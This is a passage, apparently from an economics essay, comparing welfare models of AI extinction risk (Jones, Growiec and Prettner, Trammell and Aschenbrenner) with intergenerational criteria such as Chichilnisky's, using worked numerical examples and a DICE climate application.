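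In the example above, the long future contributes more than the short one if its probability exceeds about one in 1,600. Chappell's 1% is well above this threshold, and one in 100,000 is well below it. For AI, which future contributes more depends mostly on how likely a successful launch is to keep the other dangers low for a very long time, and neither of them has estimated that probability.

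## Economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

The running example assumes a successful launch raises wellbeing from 0.5 to 0.9. Economists who model the same choice calculate the improvement from growth in consumption and estimate the value of survival from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Their conclusions range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to rejecting a one-in-50,000 chance. This range is due more to assumptions about wellbeing and lifespan than to assumptions about generations.

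### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected total wellbeing is

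e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ

Here h is the yearly extinction hazard, N is the population, u(c) is a person's wellbeing at the consumption level c reached after T years of growth, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference.

One more year of use adds g × c × u′(c) to each survivor's wellbeing, where g is the growth rate and u′(c) is the wellbeing from an extra dollar. It also costs each person h × u(c) on average. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

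u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because official valuations imply $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10%/1%, or 10. People value a year of life more as they get richer, so the planner runs the AI until the value rises from 6 to 10.

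How long that takes depends on η, the elasticity from the Ramsey formula, which is called risk aversion in these models. If η is 1, wellbeing is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10. If η is 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough.

| Risk aversion (η) | Time the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
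|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/h is 5, which is below the threshold of 6, so the planner should not start the AI, whatever the value of η. Risk aversion affects how long to run the AI, but not whether to start it. The planner should start only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones says that he made up the figures of 1% and 2%, and moving from one to the other cuts the recommended running time from 40 years to zero.

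The planner also gains surprisingly little by accepting the 40-year gamble. On Jones's logarithmic scale, wellbeing rises from 6 to 10 if humanity avoids extinction. The chance of that is 67%, so expected wellbeing rises only to 6.7, an improvement of 12%.

People alive at the same time would disagree about whether to take the gamble, because the poor gain more from growth. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%.

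### Why population and the discount rate cancel out

Neither N nor ρ appears in the stopping rule, because both scale the gain and the loss equally. They do so because every generation has the same chance, e^(−hT), of living at the higher level of consumption, and otherwise does not live at all. Expected wellbeing is therefore constant across generations. A discounted sum, the long-run average and the existing-people criterion all rank constant streams in the same order. For example, all three rank LAUNCH NOW, at 0.72 throughout, above NEVER, at 0.5.

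The planner would stop at the same level of consumption if the growth and risk arrived year by year instead of all at once, because one more year would still offer everyone living afterwards the same percentage gain and the same chance of losing everything.

Jones's simple model leaves out the conflict in the running example, where one generation waits and later ones get a safer launch. Jones notes that delay might be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. The model therefore shows that generations can agree on how much risk to take for growth, but not that they would agree on when to take it.

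### Longer lives and larger populations

In Jones's second model, adopting the AI brings a one-off extinction risk, and success may lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

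| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Wellbeing has a ceiling if η is above 1. With η at 2, Americans today are at 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would add only a sixth. The 20% risk from LAUNCH NOW would then be too high for any gain in consumption, because expected wellbeing would be at most 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, below today's 6. If η is 1 or lower, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer a higher η.

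The ceiling does not apply to extra years of life, because a life twice as long contains twice as much wellbeing. This is why halving mortality raises the limit so much. Jones assumes a far smaller gain in lifespan than Bostrom's timing model does, in which life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400.

Jones then gives later generations more weight by lowering the discount rate. With η at 2, infinite consumption and no change in mortality, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Even without AI, ordinary growth of 2% would halve the distance to the ceiling on utility every 35 years, so AI only brings forward what later generations would have had. If AI halves mortality, however, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones concludes that people who care about the long term might accept enormous risks for an AI that extends life.

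That conclusion depends on the model's fixed birth rate. With births fixed at that rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who adds up wellbeing counts all the additional people. Jones gives a second example to show that the conclusion doesn't require endless population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, an undiscounted total justifies a risk of up to 50%, but the population still doubles. If the population could not grow, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not change.

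Jones's formula can separate these cases. The table again shows the highest acceptable risk, with η at 2 and infinite consumption.

| Who counts | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 1% pure time preference | 7.1% | 30% |
| People alive now, no pure time preference | 4.8% | 52% |
| Everyone, birth rate fixed (Jones's low-discount case) | 3.1% | 91% |
| Everyone, population constant, 0.1% pure time preference | 0.7% | 0.7% |

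The first row matches Jones's main case because removing births and setting ρ at 1% gives the same formula. Longer lives always benefit people alive now, but to a planner who counts everyone, they matter only if they increase the number of people alive at one time. Someone whose view is close to the total view could therefore accept a 91% risk or refuse a 1% risk, depending on whether Earth, or space, has room for the extra people.

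### Paying for safety when future generations do not count

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that someone will build the AI and asks what safety is worth to people alive now. A person with income y spends x on reducing the risk over a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximize

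u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the wellbeing of the rest of the person's own life and β discounts it to the present. The best choice satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. To include later generations, a planner would add their welfare to V. Jones sets that welfare to zero, so he applies the existing-people criterion.

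A quick estimate of the optimal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, which put safety spending at 1.8% of consumption. The 180 comes from dividing the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life by yearly consumption of $56,000.

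For the full calculation, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
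| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending is less effective (a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk) | 7.2% |
| Spending is more effective (a year's GDP removes 80%) | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future population counts as well | 29.5% |

More effective spending lowers the optimal budget because less money achieves the same result. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

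Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending of at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations. These results depend on the ranges he chose. They show that large budgets can be justified without extreme assumptions, but they are not evidence of what the money would achieve.

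In 33% of the simulations, the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety to justify the lost consumption. Jones's approximate rule is to spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%.

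Counting one future population as large as the present one, with each life worth twice a 40-year-old's remaining years, raises average spending in the simulations to 18.4% of GDP and cuts the share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing to 15%. Counting 1,000 such populations in the main case would raise the best budget to about 83% of GDP but lower the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.50%, because Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the original risk.

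The weight on later generations matters more when the risk is small. In the exact version of the main case, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%. A planner who counted 1,000 future populations would spend something at any risk above about one in a million. At the risks of 5% or more that many AI researchers expect, the present generation's self-interest alone justifies a large budget if Jones is even roughly right about how effective the spending would be.

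### Why Growiec and Prettner tolerate so little risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner divide the future according to four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over important decisions, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing, and, if they do not at first, whether the AI will correct them itself when new facts show them to be harmful. With probabilities p₁ to p₄ that each step goes the dangerous way, the chance of catastrophe is

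p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Even odds at every step give about 19%. In their calculations, rapid growth comes only with an AI takeover, so the planner cannot have that growth without accepting the risk. Unlike Jones, they also allow extinction to come long after the launch, for example because the side effects of rapid growth accumulate.

Their main case has an η of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30% a year.

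| How extinction could happen | When the planner would still develop the AI |
|---|---|
| By chance, immediately after the takeover | If the probability is below 0.28% |
| By chance after 50 years, with an immediate risk of 0.003% as well | If the probability of the later disaster is below 1.2% |
| With certainty, on a known date | If the date is at least 196 years after the takeover |
| Through a yearly hazard that keeps rising with consumption | Never |

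The limit for an immediate extinction risk is 45% if η is 1, 0.28% if η is 1.5 and about 0.001% if η is 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, the planner would probably avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless it was almost completely safe.

The ceiling on wellbeing explains only part of this drop, and the rest comes from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their formula gives zero wellbeing at a consumption of 1, which stands for the minimum a person needs to survive. The limits they report fit a present consumption of about 47,000, which looks like a yearly amount in dollars. On that scale, a person could survive on a dollar a year, and nearly everyone is already so close to the ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption if η is 1.5, and about 47,000 years if η is 2. Jones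 used 6 years, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their scale to give about 4.

The table repeats the calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption and everything else unchanged.

| Risk aversion (η) | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

With higher risk aversion, the planner is still much more cautious but no longer needs near-certain safety. A limit of 16% falls within the 10 to 25% that leaders of AI companies have mentioned as their own estimates of the danger, so it is unclear under the model whether a launch would be justified.

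Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption the planner would permanently give up to eliminate the risk. They do this only for an η of 1, and say that with a higher η the planner would give up almost everything. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and about 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction together with a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

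These sacrifices are less severe than they sound, because if consumption grows by 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it sets people back by only about seven years. The figures also assume that the sacrifice would eliminate the risk entirely, which may not be possible. Growiec and Prettner compare them with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and call the shortfall colossal. The comparison supports spending more, but it cannot show how much more, because their model, unlike Jones's, does not include how much each dollar of safety work reduces the risk.

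### When faster growth shortens the danger

Jones treats a world that stops developing AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that dangerous technologies already exist, so stopping is also risky. In their first model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, so the total risk of passing through a dangerous stage depends on the hazard at each level and the time spent there. If a stage has a hazard of 0.5% a year and takes 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If it takes 50 years, the chance is 22%. A society that stopped partway through would face the hazard every year and eventually destroy itself.

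This argument helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall even though technology keeps getting more dangerous. In the model, a planner can sacrifice consumption to reduce the hazard. When society is poor, an extra dollar of consumption is valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner accepts growing danger. As society gets richer, the extra dollar becomes less valuable and the future becomes worth more, so the planner buys more and more safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

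Long-term survival is possible in this model only if η is above 1. If η equals 1, extra consumption stays attractive enough that the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for humanity to survive forever. If η is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with growth and discount rates of 2%, an η of 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. With these values, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

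Faster growth lowers the total risk in this model at any positive discount rate, so even a planner who cares little about distant generations makes them safer by speeding growth. But the discount rate still matters, since halving it eventually cuts the yearly hazard by about 43% with the illustrative figures. Growth also lowers the hazard, because richer people pay more for safety, but technology would have to advance 16-fold to match that cut, which takes about 139 years at 2% growth.

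These results apply to ongoing dangers. If each new technology instead brings a fixed one-off risk, as in Jones's models, developing technologies faster does not change the total risk. If developing several at once makes each more dangerous, faster development can increase the total risk, although a planner could still reverse this by spending enough extra on safety.

The acceleration must also bring safety forward along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time regardless of technology. Speeding up technology alone can then turn possible survival into certain extinction. The running example is similar, because waiting 30 years cuts the launch risk from 20% to 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports general economic growth more than an early launch. In a 2025 version of the paper, they find that the growth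 rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high, so a planner concerned only with survival would not usually choose stagnation.

Gan models both kinds of danger for a single AI company. Slower development adds months of exposure to existing systems and does not by itself change the risk of each advance, so a delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time well. In one plan, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its normal development path. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the loss separately, so a reader can apply any welfare criterion to them. On these figures, even people who cared only about their own lives would probably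 choose the delay.

### What changes with the weight on later generations

A lower discount rate can make a planner accept either less or more extinction risk, depending on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. The table shows the highest one-off extinction risk the planner would accept for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%. It uses Jones's formula and assumes a constant population and no change in lifespan.

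| Risk aversion (η) | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only if wellbeing has no ceiling. In that case, the benefit of faster growth keeps increasing with time, so a patient planner has more to gain. If there is a ceiling, slower growth eventually brings people almost the same wellbeing, and a patient planner has more to lose from extinction. As the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, the highest risk they find acceptable rises from 34% to 88% if η is 1 (no ceiling), but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% if η is 1.5 (a ceiling). An analyst who wants to know what concern for later generations implies about AI must therefore first decide whether wellbeing has a ceiling.

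Several of the models' main conclusions do not depend on concern for future generations. Jones's rule for when to stop the AI is the same at every discount rate, and his case for spending heavily to reduce a 1% risk gives later generations no weight. The stopping rule depends on risk aversion, the yearly risk and the value of a year of life, while the amount to spend depends mostly on how well safety spending works. The largest risks become acceptable to people alive now mainly because AI might lengthen their lives, not because it would make them richer.

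The weight given to later generations determines whether a planner would accept an AI that is certain to end humanity on a distant date. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, the planner would accept it if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 5%, 118 years would be enough, while at 0.2% the planner would require 3,567. With Jones's value of life, the minimum falls from 196 years to about 63, within the lifetime of many people already born. A planner who did not discount would refuse the AI however late the extinction.

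## Criteria that give weight to both the present and the long run

A planner who discounts wellbeing at 3% a year could accept an AI that was certain to end humanity in a few centuries. Following the long-run average instead could justify imposing any sacrifice on the first ten generations. To address both problems, Chichilnisky adds a discounted sum of wellbeing to its long-run level. This criterion avoids dictatorship by either the present or the future, but it has practical problems.

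### A weighted sum of two dictatorships

The Chichilnisky criterion scores a stream as

W = (1 − α) × D + α × L

D is the discounted sum, with weights scaled to add up to 1. L is the long-run level of wellbeing. If a stream settles down, L is the level it settles at. The weight α on the long run lies between 0 and 1.

Chichilnisky (2010) explains the idea in *Sustainable development* using a finite future. The planner gives later generations less and less weight, but adds extra weight for the last one. An infinite future has no last generation, so the extra weight goes to the long-run level of welfare.

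The mixture passes both tests. With α at 0.36, a constant wellbeing of 0.5 scores 0.01 higher than a constant 0.49. Suppose an opponent can change only what happens after some generation, and gives everyone later 0 in the first stream and 1 in the second. Under a discounted sum alone, the change matters less the later it starts, so a late enough change cannot reverse the ranking. Under the mixture, the change shifts the comparison by at least 0.36 however late it starts, which is enough to reverse the ranking, so the mixture is not a dictatorship of the present.

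If the opponent can change only early generations, they cannot affect the comparison under the long-run average. Under the mixture, changing the first generation alone shifts the comparison by about 0.38, so the mixture is not a dictatorship of the future either. The mixture is also Pareto-sensitive, because its discounted part gives every generation some weight.

In the running example, LAUNCH NOW scores 0.72 on both parts. At a discount rate of 3%, WAIT ONE GENERATION scores 0.644 on the discounted part and 0.855 on the long-run part. Waiting ranks higher if

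0.644 × (1 − α) + 0.855 × α > 0.72

which requires a long-run weight above about 36%. The threshold rises with the discount rate, but only up to a point.

| Discount rate on wellbeing | Waiting ranks higher if the long-run weight exceeds |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | 0 |
| 2% | 16% |
| 3% | 36% |
| 5% | 51% |
| Any rate, however high | 62% |

These percentages depend on how the planner scales the discounted part. If the planner instead adds up years, giving the first year a weight of 1, the discounted weights total about 34 and the 36% becomes 95%. The trade-off between generations stays the same, so a long-run weight means little without its scale.

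### What the characterisation theorem adds

Chichilnisky also proved that every criterion that meets her requirements has this form if it is also continuous and independent. Continuity means that the score does not jump when wellbeing changes slightly. Independence means that the rate at which the planner trades one generation's wellbeing for another's does not depend on how well off they are. The criterion must then be the sum of two parts. The first gives each generation a positive weight, and these weights have a finite total but need not fall at a constant rate. The second is unaffected by changes in the wellbeing of any finite number of generations.

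Independence is a strong condition because it rules out giving priority to worse-off generations. Without it, other kinds of criteria can meet her requirements, including a mixture of a discounted sum and the wellbeing of the worst-off generation.

Chichilnisky's theorem does not give a formula for the long-run part. To score every stream, the planner must assign a long-run level even to streams that never settle at one level. Chichilnisky does this with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that a consistent assignment exists but does not specify which one to use. A stream that alternates between 0 and 1 could receive any long-run level from 0 to 1.

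Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, instead use an explicit version, the limit of the discounted average of wellbeing as the discount rate falls towards zero. This limit is one half for the alternating stream, but streams whose averages never settle get no score, so the criterion is no longer complete. This makes no difference in the running example, where every stream settles by the second generation.

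The long-run part of the criterion gives no value to anything that happens in a single year, so no list of yearly prices can reproduce it. Chichilnisky concludes that a resource whose value lies mostly in the long run may look almost worthless in an ordinary present-value calculation.

### Why it can pay to postpone forever

Suppose every generation has a wellbeing of 0.6. Any one generation can plant a forest, which lowers its own wellbeing to 0.3 and raises every later generation's to 0.7. The planner discounts at 3% and gives the discounted and long-run parts equal weight.

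| Who plants the forest | Score |
|---|---|
| First generation | 0.581 |
| Second | 0.622 |
| Third | 0.639 |
| Fourth | 0.645 |
| Tenth | just under 0.650 |
| Nobody | 0.600 |

The long-run part rises by the same amount whichever generation plants, while the loss to the discounted part shrinks with each postponement. It is therefore always better to leave the planting to the next generation, but never planting is worse than planting in any generation after the first, so there is no best plan.

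Asheim and Ekeland's proof for a standard growth model uses the same reasoning. If a plan ends where the discounted planner would end, switching very late to a path with a higher long-run level improves it. If the plan ends anywhere else, following the discounted planner's path for longer before switching improves it.

An AI launch can have the same problem. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20% and falls by 2% a year, with a 3% discount rate and a long-run weight of 60%. Launching immediately scores 0.720, launching after 30 years 0.730, after 100 years 0.733 and after 200 years 0.738. The score keeps rising towards 0.74 with further delay, but a planner who never launches gets only 0.5. This can happen when the risk falls at a lower rate than the discount rate. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead, the best launch date would be about 17.5 years away.

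### Plans that later generations abandon

Later planners with the same criterion may not keep to the date today's planner chooses. In the forest example, the first generation gives the fourth only 2% of the total weight. When the fourth generation decides, it gives itself 30%, while the long run still gets 50%. It then faces the same choice as the first generation did and would rather leave the planting to a later generation, so the forest is never planted if every generation does the same.

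This fault extends beyond Chichilnisky's criterion. Asheim and Ekeland cite the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, who showed that a group whose members discount at different rates will make inconsistent plans if it respects unanimous preferences and lets no single member decide everything. The mixture is in effect a compromise between someone who discounts and someone who does not, so it has the same problem.

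Chichilnisky and colleagues later proposed an extinction-discounted sum that gives later planners no reason to change the plan, because they assume that the chance of humanity surviving from one future generation to the next stays the same as time passes. But the sum has no separate long-run part if extinction is certain.

### Treating generations as players in a game

Asheim and Ekeland respond by giving up the search for a single best plan. In their model, each generation controls only a short period and expects later generations to follow a rule that depends on the capital or natural resources they inherit. The rule is an equilibrium if no generation gains by breaking it.

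The outcome depends on how much an extra unit of the stock yields. If the discount rate is 3% and extra capital yields more than 3% a year, generations save exactly as a discounted planner would, however much weight the criterion gives the long run. Each generation might like its successors to save more, but it cannot make them.

If an extra unit of forest yields less than 3% a year, a planner who discounts at 3% would cut trees until the yield rose to 3%. Generations that also value the long run may keep more of the forest. Clearing one unit provides one unit of consumption now and loses r units every year afterwards, where r is the yield on that unit. In the discounted part of their criterion, measured as a yearly average, the gain counts as 3% of a unit and the loss as r. In the long-run part, the gain counts as zero and the loss again as r. Clearing is therefore worthwhile only if (1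 − α) × 3% is greater than r, where α is the weight on the long-run part. With equal weights, the generations would keep any forest where an extra unit yields at least 1.5% a year.

This works because each generation knows that no later one would replant what it clears, so it cannot rely on its successors to protect the long run. The game has many equilibria, but Asheim and Ekeland show that the outcome is essentially unique if each generation chooses a nearly best rule and expects later ones to do the same.

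They find this outcome attractive because it protects descendants who would otherwise be poorer, without requiring unlimited saving for descendants who will be richer. Their model contains no risk, which they leave to future research, so it does not yet cover a launch that might kill everyone.

### Limiting the choice of plans

Another repair is to rule out the plans that make endless postponement possible. Figuières and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, let the planner choose only among blends of the best path under discounting and a path that keeps the resource permanently at the level that gives the highest sustainable wellbeing. The planner therefore cannot follow one path for centuries and then switch to the other. A best blend exists under fairly weak conditions, and in some cases it also benefits the generations in between. But the restriction is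 a practical device that the original criterion does not justify.

Chichilnisky shows that a best path can also exist if the discount rate falls towards zero. Suppose the planner in the forest example gives generation g a discounted weight proportional to 1/g². The best plan is then for the seventh generation to plant. But when the seventh generation makes its own decision, it counts itself as the first, so it would abandon that plan and leave the planting for another six generations.

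### Discounting with a survival requirement

In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky offers a practical interpretation that replaces the weight on the long run with a constraint. She proves that maximising a discounted sum subject to a requirement of long-run survival is equivalent to maximising a criterion that combines the present and the long run.

The running example shows how a limit implies a long-run weight. Suppose the planner discounts at 3% but requires at least a 90% chance that humanity survives. LAUNCH NOW gives only an 80% chance, so the planner must reject it. Waiting has a higher discounted score than NEVER, so the planner waits. Compared with launching now, waiting lowers the discounted part by 0.076 and raises the long-run part by 0.135, so the planner gives up about 0.56 units of discounted wellbeing for each long-run unit gained. The mixture trades the two parts at that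 rate when α/(1 − α) is 0.56, so α is again 36%. A planner who accepts the survival requirement therefore acts as if the long-run weight were at least 36%.

Such a requirement is easier to explain to a regulator than a weight on the infinite future. But someone still has to decide how high the chance of survival must be. The requirement also does not prevent endless postponement if a later generation can always meet it.

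In Chichilnisky's main example, an economy that depends on trees, the sacrifice cannot be postponed. Unless people limit cutting during an initial period, the trees will later die out and wellbeing will fall to zero. Suppose wellbeing is normally 0.6, sparing the trees lowers it by 0.1 for each of the first three generations, and not sparing them reduces it to zero for every generation after the fifth. At a 3% discount rate, the sacrifice lowers discounted wellbeing by 0.093 and the trees' survival adds only 0.007, so a planner who discounts at this rate lets them die. Under the mixture, a long-run weight of about 13% is enough to save them.

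### A test in a climate model

In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017) applied the criterion to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. DICE calculates how much carbon dioxide to cut each decade, given the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. A computer cannot calculate wellbeing in the infinite future, so they used undiscounted wellbeing in 2200 instead. They kept Nordhaus's 1.5% discount rate on wellbeing and varied the weights on the criterion's two parts.

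| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | In 2055 | In 2105 | Warming in 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 16% | 27% | 44% | 3.5°C |
| Undiscounted sum | 25% | 41% | 67% | 2.4°C |
| Mixture, weight of 10⁻⁹ on the discounted part | 18% | 27% | 46% | 3.3°C |
| Mixture, weight of 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 29% | 100% | 2.3°C |
| Mixture, weight of 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9°C |
| Wellbeing in 2200 only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9°C |

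The long-run part made no difference over most of the range of weights. Giving the final period a weight of one in 60, as if it were one period among many, led to the same policy as ordinary discounting. The policy changed substantially only when the discounted part had almost no weight, and then it changed abruptly. Botzen and colleagues note that such weights are small only relative to the scales in the model. Their discounted weights do not add up to 1, so their figures can't be compared with the 36% in the running example.

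The run with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ illustrates Asheim's complaint about generations in the middle. Emissions start higher than under ordinary discounting, which benefits people in the early decades, and then fall sharply around 2100 to benefit the final period. Botzen and colleagues see this as a possible reason to prefer an undiscounted sum, which spreads the effort more evenly.

Lowering the discount rate can also weaken the climate policy. With a weight of 10⁻¹¹, cutting the rate from 1.5% to 0.1% raises peak warming from about 1.0°C to 2.0°C. A lower rate increases the sum of the discounted weights, so the discounted part gains influence relative to the single final term.

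The most extreme runs are doubtful evidence of what the criterion recommends. When only wellbeing in 2200 counts, the model's output in 2195 is $322 trillion, compared with $781 trillion under ordinary discounting. In the standard version of DICE, 3.5°C of warming destroys about 3% of output, so avoiding that damage cannot explain why a planner concerned only with 2200 would choose an economy less than half as large.

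In an earlier test, the economist Richard Tol replaced the long-run part of the criterion with a penalty for carbon dioxide concentrations above a safe level in 2200. He found that this version justified stricter policy than discounting did, but Botzen and colleagues think it is closer to a precautionary rule.

Of the worked policy applications, DICE is the closest to a decision about AI. The mathematics database MaRDI lists nearly fifty works that cite Chichilnisky's 1996 article. Their titles mostly concern growth, natural resources, climate and the theory of choice, and none mentions AI. The economic models of AI by Jones, by Growiec and Prettner, and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner all discount future wellbeing without adding a separate term for the long run.

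### Rivals that depend on who is worse off

Several rival criteria give more weight to the future only if future people would be worse off. One is sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which belongs to a class of criteria that Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden constructed. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, calculate it backwards from the end of a stream of wellbeing. At each step, they compare a generation's wellbeing with the score of everything that follows. If the future scores at least as high, they combine the two as an ordinary discounted sum would; otherwise, they keep only the future's score.

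Dietz and Asheim applied their criterion to the DICE climate-economy model, with uncertain values for the climate's sensitivity and the damage from warming. In some cases, later generations ended up poorer than earlier ones. Strict emission cuts then raised welfare under their criterion, even at a fairly high discount rate, but not under ordinary discounting.

In the running example, the criterion gives the same result as ordinary discounting because wellbeing never falls from one generation to the next. Waiting scores 0.644 at a 3% discount rate, so the planner launches now. Scoring each outcome separately lowers the score for waiting slightly, to 0.629, because after a failed later launch the first generation is better off than successors who never exist, and its 0.5 drops out of the score.

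Stéphane Zuber and Asheim proposed rank-discounted utilitarianism, which ranks generations from worst off to best off and discounts by rank instead of by date. In the running example, the worst-off generation under waiting is also the earliest, so waiting again scores 0.644 and the planner launches.

The two criteria can disagree when wellbeing dips and recovers. Suppose the first generation has a wellbeing of 0.7, a disruptive transition leaves the second with 0.3, and everyone later has 0.9. Ordinary discounting at 3% gives this stream a score of 0.637. Sustainable discounting ignores the first generation and gives a score of 0.544. Rank discounting gives the most weight to the 0.3 and the next most to the 0.7, so the score is 0.496.

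Neither criterion is Pareto-sensitive, but according to Asheim and Ekeland, both pass the two dictatorship tests, and later generations in their growth model have no reason to abandon the best plan.

The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, proposed by Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Ngo Van Long, adds the wellbeing of the worst-off generation to a discounted sum:

W = θ × D + (1 − θ) × (wellbeing of the worst-off generation)

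The criterion meets all four of Chichilnisky's conditions. The discounted part makes it sensitive to every generation, and a bad enough outcome in the far future can always lower the second part. It does not take the form given in her theorem because it violates independence.

In the running example, the part of the criterion that considers the worst-off generation counts against waiting, since waiting leaves the first generation at 0.5. At a 3% discount rate, the planner therefore launches now for any value of θ. At 1%, where ordinary discounting favours waiting, the planner still launches now if the worst-off generation has more than about 16% of the weight. Botzen and colleagues report a similar result for climate policy. Tol found that this criterion required stricter emission cuts than discounting did only under extreme assumptions, such as a high probability that wellbeing would decline.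 In a growing economy, the present generation is usually the worst off.

| Criterion | Passes both dictatorship tests? | Pareto-sensitive? | Later generations keep the plan? | Choice in the example at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chichilnisky criterion | Yes | Yes | Not always | WAIT if the long-run weight exceeds 36% |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes, in the growth model | LAUNCH NOW |
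| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes, in the growth model | LAUNCH NOW |
| Mixed Bentham–Rawls | Yes | Yes | Not always | LAUNCH NOW |

The three rival criteria protect descendants from being poorer than their ancestors. In the running example, waiting makes descendants richer, so none favours waiting more than ordinary discounting does at the same rate. They can recommend waiting only at discount rates below about 1.6%.

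### A moral parliament

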